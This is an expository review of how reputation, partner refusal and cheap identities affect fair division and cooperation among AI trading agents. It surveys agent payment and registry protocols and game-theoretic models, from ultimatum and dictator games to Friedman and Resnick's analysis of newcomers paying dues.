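# Refusing low-reputation partners: fair division among AI agents when identities are cheap

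## Splitting a sum, judging partners and refusing to deal

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, with little step-by-step direction. Some agents now carry money and trade for their principals, often with strangers. People who deal with strangers have long relied on reputation. They ask how a stranger treated earlier partners, and they refuse to deal with those who behaved badly. This is harder to do with agents, because anyone can easily create a new agent, rename an old one or copy somebody else's.

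Suppose a small trading firm sends an agent to buy a table of today's shipping prices. Two sellers offer it for six cents. One has 340 ratings from the past eight months, most of them good. The other registered an hour ago and has no ratings. The buyer cannot inspect the data before paying, and the sum is too small to sue over. The seller with the record seems safer, though its ratings might come from its own accounts. The newcomer might be an honest firm on its first day, or a seller of stale data that has just abandoned an account with a bad reputation. The purchase is otherwise routine. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes developers who load an agent's wallet with an allowance and let it pay for live data, computing power or code checks without asking a person to approve each purchase.

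### Three games

Researchers study choices like these with small games. In the dictator game, one player holds a sum of 1, gives the other player a share x and keeps 1 − x. The other player cannot refuse the share. A dictator who cares only about money gives 0, so a positive x measures willingness to give when the rules don't require it.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers x, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 1 − x and the responder gets x. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. The game measures both the offer and the lowest offer the responder will accept. The offer alone is ambiguous, since a proposer may offer half out of fairness or fear of rejection. Having the same player play both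 games helps separate these motives. Someone who gives 0.2 as dictator and offers 0.45 as proposer is adding roughly 0.25 because of the veto.

A party's outside option is what it gets if this deal does not happen, and in real bargaining it is seldom zero. If the sum is 1 and the outside options are p for the proposer and r for the responder, the deal creates a gain of 1 − p − r. Splitting that gain equally leaves the responder with r + (1 − p − r)/2. For example, if the responder could get 0.2 elsewhere and the proposer nothing, the gain is 0.8, and the fair division gives the responder 0.6 and the proposer 0.4. Fair division in this sense gives each party half the sum only when their outside options are equal. Refusal can therefore change the terms of a deal as well as prevent it, because a seller whom most buyers avoid has a poor outside option and has to settle for less from anyone still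 willing to trade.

In the donation game, a donor can pay a cost c, between 0 and 1, to give the recipient 1. Helping creates 1 − c of new value, whereas a gift in the dictator game only divides an existing sum. Two players who help each other in turn each end with 1 − c, two who never help end with 0, and a helper whose partner does not return the favour ends with −c. The game measures cooperation, meaning willingness to bear a cost that makes the pair better off.

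### Honest, cooperative and equal

Traders in a market can cooperate well and still divide the gains unevenly. Suppose the table of shipping prices is worth ten cents to the buyer and costs the seller two cents to supply. The gain is eight cents, and a price of six cents splits it evenly. If the price is nine cents and the seller delivers what it advertised, the seller has dealt honestly and both sides gain, but the seller gets seven cents and the buyer gets one. If the price is six cents and the seller sends last month's figures, the seller has agreed to an equal split and then cheated.

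Much of the evidence on reputation among agents concerns honest delivery or cooperation, and applying it to equal division requires further argument. The ratings that agents collect in practice also focus on delivery. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a public registry in which a reviewer can attach labels to a score to show what it measures. The paper's examples of labels are uptime, success rate and liveness, which all concern whether the service works. A reviewer could invent a label for greed, but a buyer rarely knows that the table cost two cents to supply, so it cannot work out how the gain was shared and could keep paying nine cents indefinitely, even if it refuses every dishonest seller.

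### Judging a partner

Direct reciprocity, in which B helps A because A helped B, needs no reputation. Under indirect reciprocity, C treats A well because A helped B, even though C was not involved. C has to learn what A did and then decide whether it was good or bad. The rule that turns an observed action into a good or bad reputation is the assessment rule (also called a "social norm" in the literature).

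The details of an assessment rule matter most when someone refuses to help. Suppose A has a bad reputation, B turns A away, and C is judging B. Under the simplest rule, every refusal counts as bad, so B loses standing for avoiding a cheat. A rule that also takes A's reputation into account can excuse B. Under a stricter version, B would also lose standing for helping A. To apply either of these last two rules, C must know A's reputation at the time as well as what B did. If C thinks well of A and B doesn't, C will mistake a justified refusal for meanness.

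### Ways of refusing

A buyer that passes over a seller because of its record is opting out. It refuses before any offer is made, and both parties are left with their outside options. If other sellers offer much the same thing, the buyer loses almost nothing by opting out. In a dictator game, opting out is also a recipient's only possible defence, because the recipient cannot respond once the dictator has divided the money.

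Rejecting an offer is different from refusing a partner, and it usually costs more. A responder who turns down 0.1 in the ultimatum game loses that 0.1, and the proposer loses 0.9. The responder judges the offer and doesn't need to know who made it, so a greedy proposer can't avoid rejection by taking a new name. However, a responder can only reject terms it can see in advance. The buyer of shipping prices can reject a price of nine cents, but it can't reject stale data it hasn't yet seen.

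A third party or a victim may also pay to punish someone who behaved badly, for instance by spending 0.1 to take 0.3 away from them. This can happen after the deal is over, but only if the offender still has something to take. If the owner has already abandoned the name and left its wallet empty, the punisher spends money without any effect. One way to make sure something remains is a stake, which is money that an agent deposits and loses if misconduct is shown.

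An experiment on one of these three acts cannot replace an experiment on another. For example, people who reject low offers may or may not avoid a partner known for making them. Refusing to deal depends the most on names, because the refuser has only the partner's name and record to go on.

### How agents find, pay and rate each other

Buying that six-cent table would use several separate protocols. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, lets agents advertise their skills on "agent cards", exchange messages and track a task to completion. Payment can run over x402, which Coinbase developed and a Linux Foundation body with 40 member organisations now looks after (Linux Foundation, 2026). *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the steps. The buyer's software requests a resource, and the server replies with a price and the web's old "402 Payment Required" code. The buyer repeats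 the request with a signed authorisation. An intermediary, called the facilitator, then checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain (a public shared ledger) and pays the network fee. Almost all the money is USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

Neither protocol tells the buyer whom to trust. That is the purpose of ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain whose first draft De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published in August 2025. It defines three registries:

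- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file describing the agent and where to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores scores from clients. Anyone except the agent's owner and operators can post one, with or without proof of payment, and the registry computes no official overall grade.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who redo the job and lose a stake if they report falsely.

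The first two registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026. Developers withdrew the Validation Registry for rework, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), and Xiong and colleagues found no working copy on the three blockchains they studied. An agent that consults the official registries today therefore gets names and ratings, but not the checks meant for higher-value work. Singh describes a possible purchase in which the buyer searches the Identity Registry for the skill it needs, reads a candidate's file and ratings, negotiates over A2A, pays the seller's x402 invoice, and posts a rating that refers to the payment.

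*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had counted 386,665 across 26 networks on 3 August. Many registered identities are placeholders with no working service behind them. Grigera Naón cites a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payment transfers by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. More than 87% were for less than ten cents.

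Much of that payment traffic is not trade between separate parties. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which could be deliberate padding or a platform's internal bookkeeping. An operator can produce such payments almost for free because the facilitator covers the network fee.

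Hodge estimated how much of the genuine-looking commerce comes from agents rather than ordinary scripts, which leave the same trace. Payments across three blockchains since May 2025 totaled $52.7 million. About half of that remained after Hodge screened out self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder appeared to come from agents, or between $150,000 and $1.9 million over sixteen months. The tests may undercount, because they classify an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day as a script. Even so, the live market on these payment systems is small, so most evidence about refusal among agents has to come from models and experiments.

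### The agent, its principal and its names

The padding is possible because one operator can run thousands of wallets. Jin and colleagues point out that the owner of a registered identity can also differ from the wallet that acts for it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan, act, observe the result and repeat. An owner can swap the model and keep the agent's name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what a useful identity would have to tie together: the operator, the service address, the software version, the authority over the wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour.

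Refusing to deal with an agent deters bad conduct only if the loss reaches its principal, who can change how the agent behaves. If the principal can carry on under another name, losing custom under the first does it no harm. It is also not always clear who is responsible. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists four parties who might be to blame when an agent buys the wrong thing: the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant. An agent can also have several names for innocent reasons. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, a developer describes running one agent on three blockchains. The agent has three identity numbers and three reputation scores, and nothing on any of the blockchains proves that they belong to the same agent.

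When identities are easy to replace, three problems arise. The simplest is the identity reset. A seller sends stale prices to two hundred buyers, draws complaints, then abandons its name and registers under a new one. An hour later, it is the newcomer in the opening case. Buyers can protect themselves by treating every unknown name worse until it has a record, but this newcomer penalty also affects honest newcomers.

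In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities to fake independent support or activity. The seller opens fifty wallets, has each buy a table, and posts fifty excellent ratings. The payments return to the seller. A rule against rating one's own agent does not prevent this, because it covers only addresses the owner has openly linked to the agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges in its security notes that such attacks remain possible and leaves it to others to build systems that filter reviewers.

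An impersonator exploits another agent's genuine good record. A fraudster registers an agent with the name and description of the seller with 340 ratings, but puts its own wallet in the payment field. The fake agent has a different registry number, but a buyer has to check the number to notice. In their first draft, De Rossi and colleagues similarly left it to the user to check whether the web domain in the registry matched the one on the agent's card.

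A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A registration fee of a few dollars would make resets expensive for a seller who earns six cents a sale. It would do nothing about the fifty reviewing wallets, because clients post ratings without registering, and little about the impersonator, who needs only one name.

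## Mathematical models of refusing partners with bad reputations

Most models of reputation are evolutionary. Each simulated player follows a fixed strategy until it copies one that earns more or, occasionally, switches at random. The players have no built-in preference for fairness, so fair play spreads because it earns more, if it spreads at all. This is roughly the test that a profit-minded principal would apply to its agent.

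### A reputation for rejecting low offers

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) describes each player by two numbers, the offer x it makes as proposer and the smallest offer m it accepts as responder. Players take both roles equally often. When they know nothing about each other's past, they evolve towards making and accepting very small offers.

The reason is easier to see in a version with only two possible offers, a high one of 0.4 and a low one of 0.1. A fair player offers 0.4 and rejects 0.1. A soft player also offers 0.4 but would accept 0.1. As long as everyone offers 0.4, both types earn 1 from a turn in each role, so soft players can become common by chance. Because soft players accept low offers, greedy players, who offer and accept 0.1, then do well and eventually take over.

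Now suppose proposers sometimes find out that a responder has accepted a low offer before. Those who would have offered 0.4 cut their offers to soft players by an average of, say, 0.05. When a soft player and a fair one meet, the soft player now earns 0.95 and the fair one 1.05, so soft players no longer spread by chance. Greedy play can still win if it starts out common enough. With these numbers, it needs an initial share above 65% against fair players alone.

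Nowak and colleagues then simulated the full game with 100 players, each playing about 50 rounds per generation in both roles. They varied the fraction of players who heard about each accepted offer. When nobody heard, offers stayed close to zero. As the fraction rose, both offers and minimum demands rose towards one half.

The figure of one half depends partly on a restriction in the model. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which x + m is at most 1, so a player can't demand more as responder than it keeps as proposer. A deal also requires x to be at least m, and the two conditions together cap m at one half. In a note, they explain that without the restriction, and with well-informed proposers, responders end up with almost the entire sum. Information therefore shifts bargaining power to the responder, and the restriction stops that shift at the equal split. The reputation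 in this model is the responder's, for toughness. No player avoids a partner, and a greedy proposer's record has no effect.

*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) compares several such models with laboratory data. In two well-known models, by Gale and colleagues and by Rand and colleagues, rejecting an offer never benefits the responder. Demanding responders persist only because random changes keep reintroducing them. Both models draw each new demand evenly from the range between nothing and the full amount, so the average new demand is half and randomness alone pushes demands up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen allowed only small steps up or down, average offers and demands fell. Models of this type also predict that zero is the most common minimum demand and that higher demands are progressively rarer, which does not match laboratory data.

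This objection doesn't apply to the model of Nowak and colleagues, in which being known to reject low offers can benefit a player, and which Akdeniz and van Veelen put in a different class. Akdeniz and van Veelen's result counts against explaining rejection as leftover noise, but it doesn't establish that reputation is the right explanation, since repeated dealing is another candidate. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) found that fair play can resist unfair strategies when the same pair keeps meeting but is unstable when a pair meets only once, so repetition is little help to a buyer who will never see the seller again.

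### Image scoring and its flaw

Image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998, is the best-known assessment rule for dealings between strangers. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, a player's score rises by one each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse, and players help only those with a positive score.

This policy causes trouble when a player meets a known defector, someone who never helps. In a donation game where helping costs the donor 0.4 and gives the recipient a benefit of 1, refusing saves the player 0.4 but lowers its own score. If the next potential donor then refuses to help it, the player loses the benefit of 1, so it would have done better to help the defector. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, points out that helping defectors also erodes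 cooperation, because players who help everybody displace those who discriminate, and defectors then displace the players who help everybody.

One repair Roberts describes is standing, a rule that excuses justified refusals. It works well in models of helping but much less well for dividing money. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Social norms of fairness with reputation-based role assignment in the dictator game*, simulated a dictator game in which every dictator either splits the sum equally or keeps it all. Under image scoring, fairness dropped to around zero as players gave more weight to earnings when choosing whom to copy. Fairness also declined under simple standing when chance decided who was dictator.

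### Four strategies and 256 rules

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation*, added refusal to this game and tried every assessment rule of a certain kind. Their population has 50 players. In each round, two of them meet at random, and each is equally likely to be the dictator, who either splits the sum equally (F) or gives almost nothing (U). Every player has a good or a bad name. A strategy has two letters, one for how the player treats good recipients and one for how it treats bad recipients:

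- UU is unfair to everyone.
- UF is unfair to good recipients and fair to bad ones.
- FU is fair to good recipients and unfair to bad ones.
- FF is fair to everyone.

After each division, an observer judges the dictator good or bad, and the whole population adopts that judgment as the dictator's new reputation. The judgment can depend on the dictator's previous reputation, the recipient's reputation and the split. This gives eight possible situations, and a rule assigns good or bad to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Dictators who intend to divide fairly fail to do so 1% of the time.

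Names change much faster than strategies, so Zhang and colleagues hold the strategies fixed until the names settle, then work out what each strategy earns. A player earning g₁ then copies one earning g₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(g₂ − g₁))), where β sets how strongly earnings affect copying. New strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives, so the whole population nearly always plays the same strategy. The fairness level is the frequency of fair splits under each strategy, weighted by the share of time the population plays that strategy.

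When nobody can leave, fairness stays below 34% under all 256 rules. Reputation alone does so little because what an unfair player loses by having a bad reputation only cancels out what it gains by being unfair. In a population of FU players with good reputations, who are fair to good recipients and unfair to bad ones, each player keeps half a unit as dictator and receives half a unit as recipient, for a total of 1 over one turn in each role. A known unfair player in this population keeps almost the whole unit as dictator and receives almost nothing as recipient, so its total is also about 1.

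In the donation game, a defector whom everyone recognises earns 0 and misses the value that help creates, so there is no such tie. Dividing a fixed sum creates no value, so the loss from a bad reputation only equals the gain from greed. A tie also isn't enough to get fair play started, because a few fair players among unfair ones give away half of each sum they divide and get nothing back.

Refusal breaks the tie between fair and unfair players. If recipients refuse a bad-reputation dictator with probability p, the unfair player earns 1 − p as dictator and still earns nothing as recipient. When p is 0.5, the unfair player earns 0.5 in total, while the fair player earns 1.

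### When good dictators may leave

Which side can leave matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues first let good dictators leave when they meet bad recipients. These dictators leave half the time, and both parties then get a small payoff of 0.1. With ten of the 256 rules, fairness rises above 55%.

However, the fair splits go to recipients with bad reputations. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues examine closely, UF prevails more than 70% of the time. Under these rules, a dictator who is fair to a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, and a bad dictator who is unfair to a good recipient stays bad. Nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation, and nearly everyone gets a fair split because UF players are fair to bad recipients.

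The same kind of arithmetic shows how this could be profitable. Among UF players with bad names, each earns 0.5 in each role, or 1 in total. A UU player among them has a good name, since under these rules short-changing bad recipients is good behaviour. As dictator, it therefore leaves half its deals and collects 0.1 instead of nearly 1, for an average of about 0.55. As recipient, it gets almost nothing, because UF players are unfair to anyone with a good name. Without the option to leave, it would have earned 1, the same as the others. In this setup, leaving reduces earnings, and only for players with good names. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the behaviour isn't worth encouraging in real life.

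### When recipients may leave

Giving recipients the option to refuse promotes fairness. They refuse dictators with bad reputations half the time, and then neither party gets anything. Fairness exceeds 55% under sixteen rules, and in the cases examined closely, FU prevails more than 79% of the time.

Those sixteen rules are exactly the ones that meet three conditions. A dictator with a good reputation keeps it after splitting fairly with a good recipient and loses it after short-changing one. A dictator who short-changes a bad recipient ends up with a good reputation, whatever its reputation was before. The first two conditions each settle one of the eight situations and the third settles two, so four remain open, which gives 2^4 = 16 rules.

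| Dictator's name | Recipient's name | Split | New name under the sixteen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Good | Good | Unfair | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Fair | Either |
| Good | Bad | Unfair | Good |
| Bad | Good | Fair | Either |
| Bad | Good | Unfair | Either |
| Bad | Bad | Fair | Either |
| Bad | Bad | Unfair | Good |

Simple standing is one of these rules, and so is a harsher one called stern judging, under which being fair to a bad recipient also counts against the dictator. Image scoring isn't, because it counts every unfair split against the dictator, even when the recipient is bad. Equal division among good players depends on approving of unequal division with bad ones. This is a little uncomfortable, because anyone who gets a bad reputation by mistake will be short-changed, and whoever short-changes them will gain or keep a good one.

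The effect of mistakes depends heavily on one of the open situations, in which a dictator with a bad reputation splits fairly with a good recipient. If this restores the dictator's good reputation, about 97% of splits are fair once everyone plays FU. If it doesn't, about 86% are.

A rough calculation reproduces both numbers. Let g be the share of players with good names. A good dictator loses its name when it meets a good recipient and slips, which happens in 0.01 × g² of meetings. A bad dictator can recover only if the recipient lets it play. If fair splits restore a bad name, almost any completed turn restores it, because an FU player can also recover by short-changing a bad recipient, so recoveries happen in about (1 − p)(1 − g) of meetings. Setting losses equal to recoveries with p = 0.5 gives g ≈ 0.98, and about 97% of splits are fair after allowing for slips. If fair splits don't restore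 a bad name, the dictator has to meet a bad recipient and short-change it. Recoveries fall to (1 − p)(1 − g)², g drops to about 0.88, and fair splits drop to about 87%.

The calculation also shows why too much refusal backfires. As p rises from 0 to about 0.6, FU becomes more common and fairness increases. Beyond that point, FU gains almost nothing more, but players with bad reputations get fewer chances to recover. At p = 0.99, most of the players whom everybody shuns are fair players who once slipped. The balance then gives g as about 0.62 with redemption through fair splits and 0.50 without it. Zhang and colleagues report fairness levels near 0.6 and 0.5 at that refusal rate.

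### Roles, lost deals and the cost of refusing

These results depend on players swapping roles. An unfair player in the model is penalized partly when it is a recipient, and a firm that only sells data would never face that part of the penalty. A fair player among fair players earns 0.5 per turn in either role. A known unfair player that is dictator in a share d of its turns, and is refused with probability p, earns d(1 − p) per turn. If it is dictator half the time, any refusal makes unfairness less profitable than fairness. If it is dictator in three quarters of its turns, recipients have to refuse more than a third of the time, and if it is always dictator, more than half the time. A market with permanent sellers would therefore need refusal rates close to the point where fairness starts to fall in the original model, although nobody has run that model with fixed roles.

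Access to the better role can also reward a good reputation. Li and colleagues tested a version in which the good player is dictator whenever a good and a bad player meet. Fairness then became high under four of the eight rules that earlier work had found best at sustaining cooperation, including stern judging and simple standing. Nobody refuses a partner in this version, but players with bad reputations lose the chance to divide the money when they meet good players.

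The fairness measure also ignores the deals lost to refusal. Zhang and colleagues count how a dictator would treat the recipient it meets, whether or not the recipient stays. When everyone plays FU, this amounts to the share of completed deals that are fair. The share of all meetings that produce a fair split is lower, because a refused deal leaves both parties with nothing. At p = 0.5 the difference is small, with the 97% falling to about 96% and the 86% to about 81%. At p = 0.99 it is large. Under the rules without redemption through fair splits, about half of all meetings end in refusal, and only a quarter produce a fair split.

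The model also assumes that every recipient refuses bad dictators at the same fixed rate, whatever its strategy. This is easy to justify when the dictator would have given nothing anyway. But the seller who charged nine cents for a table worth ten still left the buyer with a one-cent gain. A buyer with no other seller at hand would lose that cent by refusing, so it may well accept the deal.

Finally, names are permanent in this model. An unfair player who kept a good name among FU players would collect 1 as dictator and 0.5 as recipient, for a total of 1.5. An unfair player who could reset their identity would have this advantage until somebody reported the new name.

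### How others judge a refusal

The model with recipient refusal assumes that leaving does not affect the recipient's reputation. This assumption avoids the flaw in image scoring, but a real community might judge recipients for leaving. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) studies what happens when leaving does affect a player's reputation.

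In their game, each member of a group can contribute to a common pool, stay in without contributing, or opt out for a small guaranteed payoff. The pool is tripled and shared equally among everyone who stayed in. If five players each contribute 1, each gets back 3 and so gains 2. If one of them contributes nothing, each player gets 2.4, and the free-rider gains the full amount. A player who opts out gets 1. Without reputation, the population cycles. Free-riders exploit contributors, opting out becomes the better choice once free-riders are common, and contributing becomes worthwhile again once most players have left. On average, players contribute about 20% of the time and opt out about half the time.

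Podder and colleagues then gave contributors a score of 1 and varied the scores for the other two choices. When free-riders got −1 and players who opted out got 0, contributions rose to about 40%. Contributions stayed around the original level when opting out scored the same as free-riding or worse, including when both scored 0. The scores therefore need to let players tell a cautious partner who opts out from an exploitative one who free-rides.

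The gain was still modest. Most of the new contributors had previously been opting out, and free-riding hardly fell. The two dominant strategies both join only when the group's average reputation is above 0, but one then contributes and the other free-rides. The reputation score therefore helps exploiters as well as honest players find cooperative groups. When Podder and colleagues also let players pay to punish each other, contributing became the most common choice under the rule that treats opting out more leniently, even though few players punished anyone.

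Refusing to join a group also does less to sustain cooperation than keeping someone out of it. In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) found that cooperation survives when a candidate needs the approval of every existing member, but collapses when anyone may join and candidates only use members' reputations to decide whether to do so. A buyer choosing a seller has a similar veto over its own deal, but it can't keep the seller out of the market by itself.

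*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) models players who help a partner either to look good or because they need that partner to stay in good condition. In this model, when partners are easy to replace, visible help increases, but anonymous help decreases because each partner's welfare matters less to the player. The net effect is more favourable when interactions are short and observers judge by the help they see. Purchases of data for a few cents are short, but much of what a careful seller does is hard for a buyer to see.

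### Private knowledge and mistaken judgements

Perhaps the most generous assumption in the dictator-game model is that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. One observer's verdict reaches all 50 players at once, and spreading it doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. In practice, one buyer may know that a seller cheats while another doesn't.

*Indirect Reciprocity with Optional Interactions and Private Information* (Olejarz, Ghang and Nowak, 2015) builds on an earlier model of optional interactions by Ghang and Nowak. Cooperators play with anyone they don't know to be a defector. Whenever a defector exploits someone, each cooperator learns of it with a fixed probability, s. After i exploitations, a fraction (1 − s)^i of the cooperators are still unaware, and only they will accept the defector's next game. Refusing is in each cooperator's own interest, because a cooperator who plays with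 a defector loses payoff and gets nothing back. The model therefore doesn't have to assume that cooperators are willing to refuse.

The speed of gossip strongly affects whether cooperators do better than defectors. Consider a single defector in a large population of cooperators, with eight opportunities to play and a benefit of 1 per act of help. If s is 0.5, the defector plays about three games on average because others refuse the rest, and earns about 3. A cooperator earns 8(1 − c), where c is the cost of helping, and so does better than the defector if c is less than about 0.63. If s is only 0.1, the defector plays about six games, and cooperators do better only if c is less than about 0.25. These figures are a best case because the model assumes that knowledge of a defector is always correct and never disappears. The model also covers only cooperation, so a greedy division of a fixed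 sum would need its own calculation.

Private knowledge harms cooperation more when it can be wrong. IST Austria's announcement of work by Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues describes models in which information is incomplete and people make mistakes. In these models, strategies that had done well in earlier ones failed to sustain cooperation, and in most cases they didn't even evolve. Disagreements can multiply because an observer who disagrees with a refusal thinks less of the refuser, others then disagree about the refuser, and so on. All sixteen rules in the dictator game are vulnerable to this because they take the recipient's reputation into account.

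*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that indirect reciprocity can survive imperfect information when players keep numerical scores instead of sorting each other into good and bad. This is probably because a single misjudgement moves a score by only one step and doesn't relabel a good partner as bad.

The type of mistake in assigning reputations also matters. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models groups of three in which players judge one another by their conduct towards the whole group. Making undeserved bad reputations rarer allowed many more combinations of rule and strategy to sustain high cooperation, while making undeserved good reputations rarer mostly added combinations with little cooperation.

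Wei and colleagues also found a trap much like the one excessive refusal creates in the dictator game. They identified 128 especially robust combinations, in which players help when all their partners are good, and good players withhold help when exactly one partner is bad. In twelve of these, either most players or almost none end up with good reputations, depending on what share start with them. In all twelve, a bad player whose partners are both bad stays bad whatever it does. If mistakes or a wave of defectors push the share of good reputations below a tipping point, bad reputations become self-sustaining, and the population can't recover by following the rule that had kept it cooperative.

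## Mathematical models of identities that can be discarded

The models described so far give every player one permanent name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation is possible when players can freely drop their names and return as strangers. They had auction sites and online support groups in mind, but their argument applies to any market where people can freely change names, and it shows fairly precisely how badly participants in such a market have to treat newcomers.

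### Paying dues

In each period, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Whatever the partner does, defecting earns a player 1 more in that period and lowers the pair's total by 1. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and is replaced by new players. Nobody knows when they will leave. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

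If names are permanent, a mild rule supports full cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who breaks it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period if still around, so there is no expected gain from breaking it as long as α is at most one half.

This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and enjoy the cooperation that newcomers get. In theory, a harsher rule solves the problem. After any defection by anyone, everybody defects forever, so a new name gives no protection. But Friedman and Resnick also assume that players occasionally do the opposite of what they intended, and under this rule one such slip would end cooperation for good. Making the collective punishment temporary doesn't help much, since in a large population somebody slips in almost every period.

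The rule that survives makes newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans with clean records cooperate with each other. Newcomers cooperate with each other and with veterans, but veterans sometimes defect against newcomers. A veteran who cheats anyone else has to return under a new name and start again as a newcomer.

Suppose players last ten periods on average, so α is 0.1, and slips are very rare. A veteran who cheats gains 1. It has a 0.9 chance of remaining for the next period, as a newcomer. It then meets a veteran with probability 0.9, and loses 2 if that veteran collects dues. Otherwise it meets another newcomer, and loses the extra 1 it could have collected as a veteran. If veterans collect dues with probability q, the expected loss is 0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or 1.71q. This equals the gain of 1 when q is about 0.58, so to deter cheating, veterans have to mistreat newcomers in more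 than half of their meetings with them.

The average loss to the whole population is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce. The loss is about 5% when α is 0.1 and 14% when α is 0.25, so free identities do much more damage in a market with a high turnover of participants than in a stable one.

Friedman and Resnick give examples of dues in practice. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

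### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium produces appreciably more cooperation than paying dues if α is below 0.3, slips are rare, and the population is large enough for slips to keep happening. Under these conditions, the waste that seems to come from mistreating newcomers who have done nothing wrong is unavoidable.

The proof starts from the fact that a veteran must expect to earn more than a newcomer, by enough to make cheating and returning under a new identity unprofitable. The most efficient way to create this gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers. Each defection takes 2 units of value from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, so it widens the gap by 3 while destroying only 1. Schemes in which newcomers build trust slowly through small deals are less efficient, because nobody receives the value that newcomers forgo.

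Mistreating newcomers only after a period with unusually many defections can avoid this problem in a small group, where one player's cheating noticeably changes how everyone treats the next newcomers. In a large population, one extra defection barely changes the count, so a cheat who returns under a new identity is treated almost the same as if they had not defected.

The theorem's other assumptions are quite favorable to reputation. It assumes that the public history is complete and true, and Friedman and Resnick explicitly leave aside whether people report honestly. Each player also uses only one name at a time, so nobody in the model fakes ratings by using several wallets at once. Allowing false reports or multiple simultaneous names would presumably raise the dues or reduce cooperation.

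### Entry fees and one name per person

An entry fee can replace the dues. If every new name costs enough, cheats won't want to buy another, and veterans can treat newcomers well from the start. A fee paid in money also isn't wasted, because somebody else receives it. Friedman and Resnick consider sharing the proceeds among current players, but this would encourage people to stay just to collect payments, and anyone who expected to leave soon wouldn't recover the fee.

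If the fee goes elsewhere, it is hard to set because players differ in wealth. In one of their examples, players last ten periods on average, and each unit paid lowers a poor player's payoff by 1 but a wealthy player's by only 0.01. Deterring a wealthy player who gains 1 by cheating therefore takes a fee of at least 100. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 in a lifetime of full cooperation, so it stays out. More generally, the best single fee often excludes some honest players and still fails to deter the richest cheats. A fee large enough to deter an agent handling thousands of dollars would also keep out a seller of six-cent tables.

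Friedman and Resnick prefer a different remedy, in which an intermediary issues each person at most one special identifier for each "arena", such as an auction site. The identifier doesn't reveal who the person is. Players defect against anyone using an ordinary name, so everyone who wants to trade takes the special identifier and keeps its record for as long as they stay. Everyone then cooperates except by mistake, and nobody has to pay dues or a fee.

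The intermediary doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. It can check an applicant's real identity, then use a blind signature to sign a new identifier without seeing it, much like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary could still guess the owner if an identifier appeared in the market just after somebody requested one, so a careful applicant would wait before using theirs.

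This remedy needs a reliable way to check real identities, and someone could still obtain several identifiers by borrowing other people's. The intermediary has to be a monopolist or share its list of applicants with competitors, because otherwise a person could get one identifier from each. A larger arena, such as a single identifier for all auction sites, would make a bad record harder to escape, but it would also connect activities that a person may have good reason to keep separate. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue the certificate to the principal.

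### How well a market can treat newcomers

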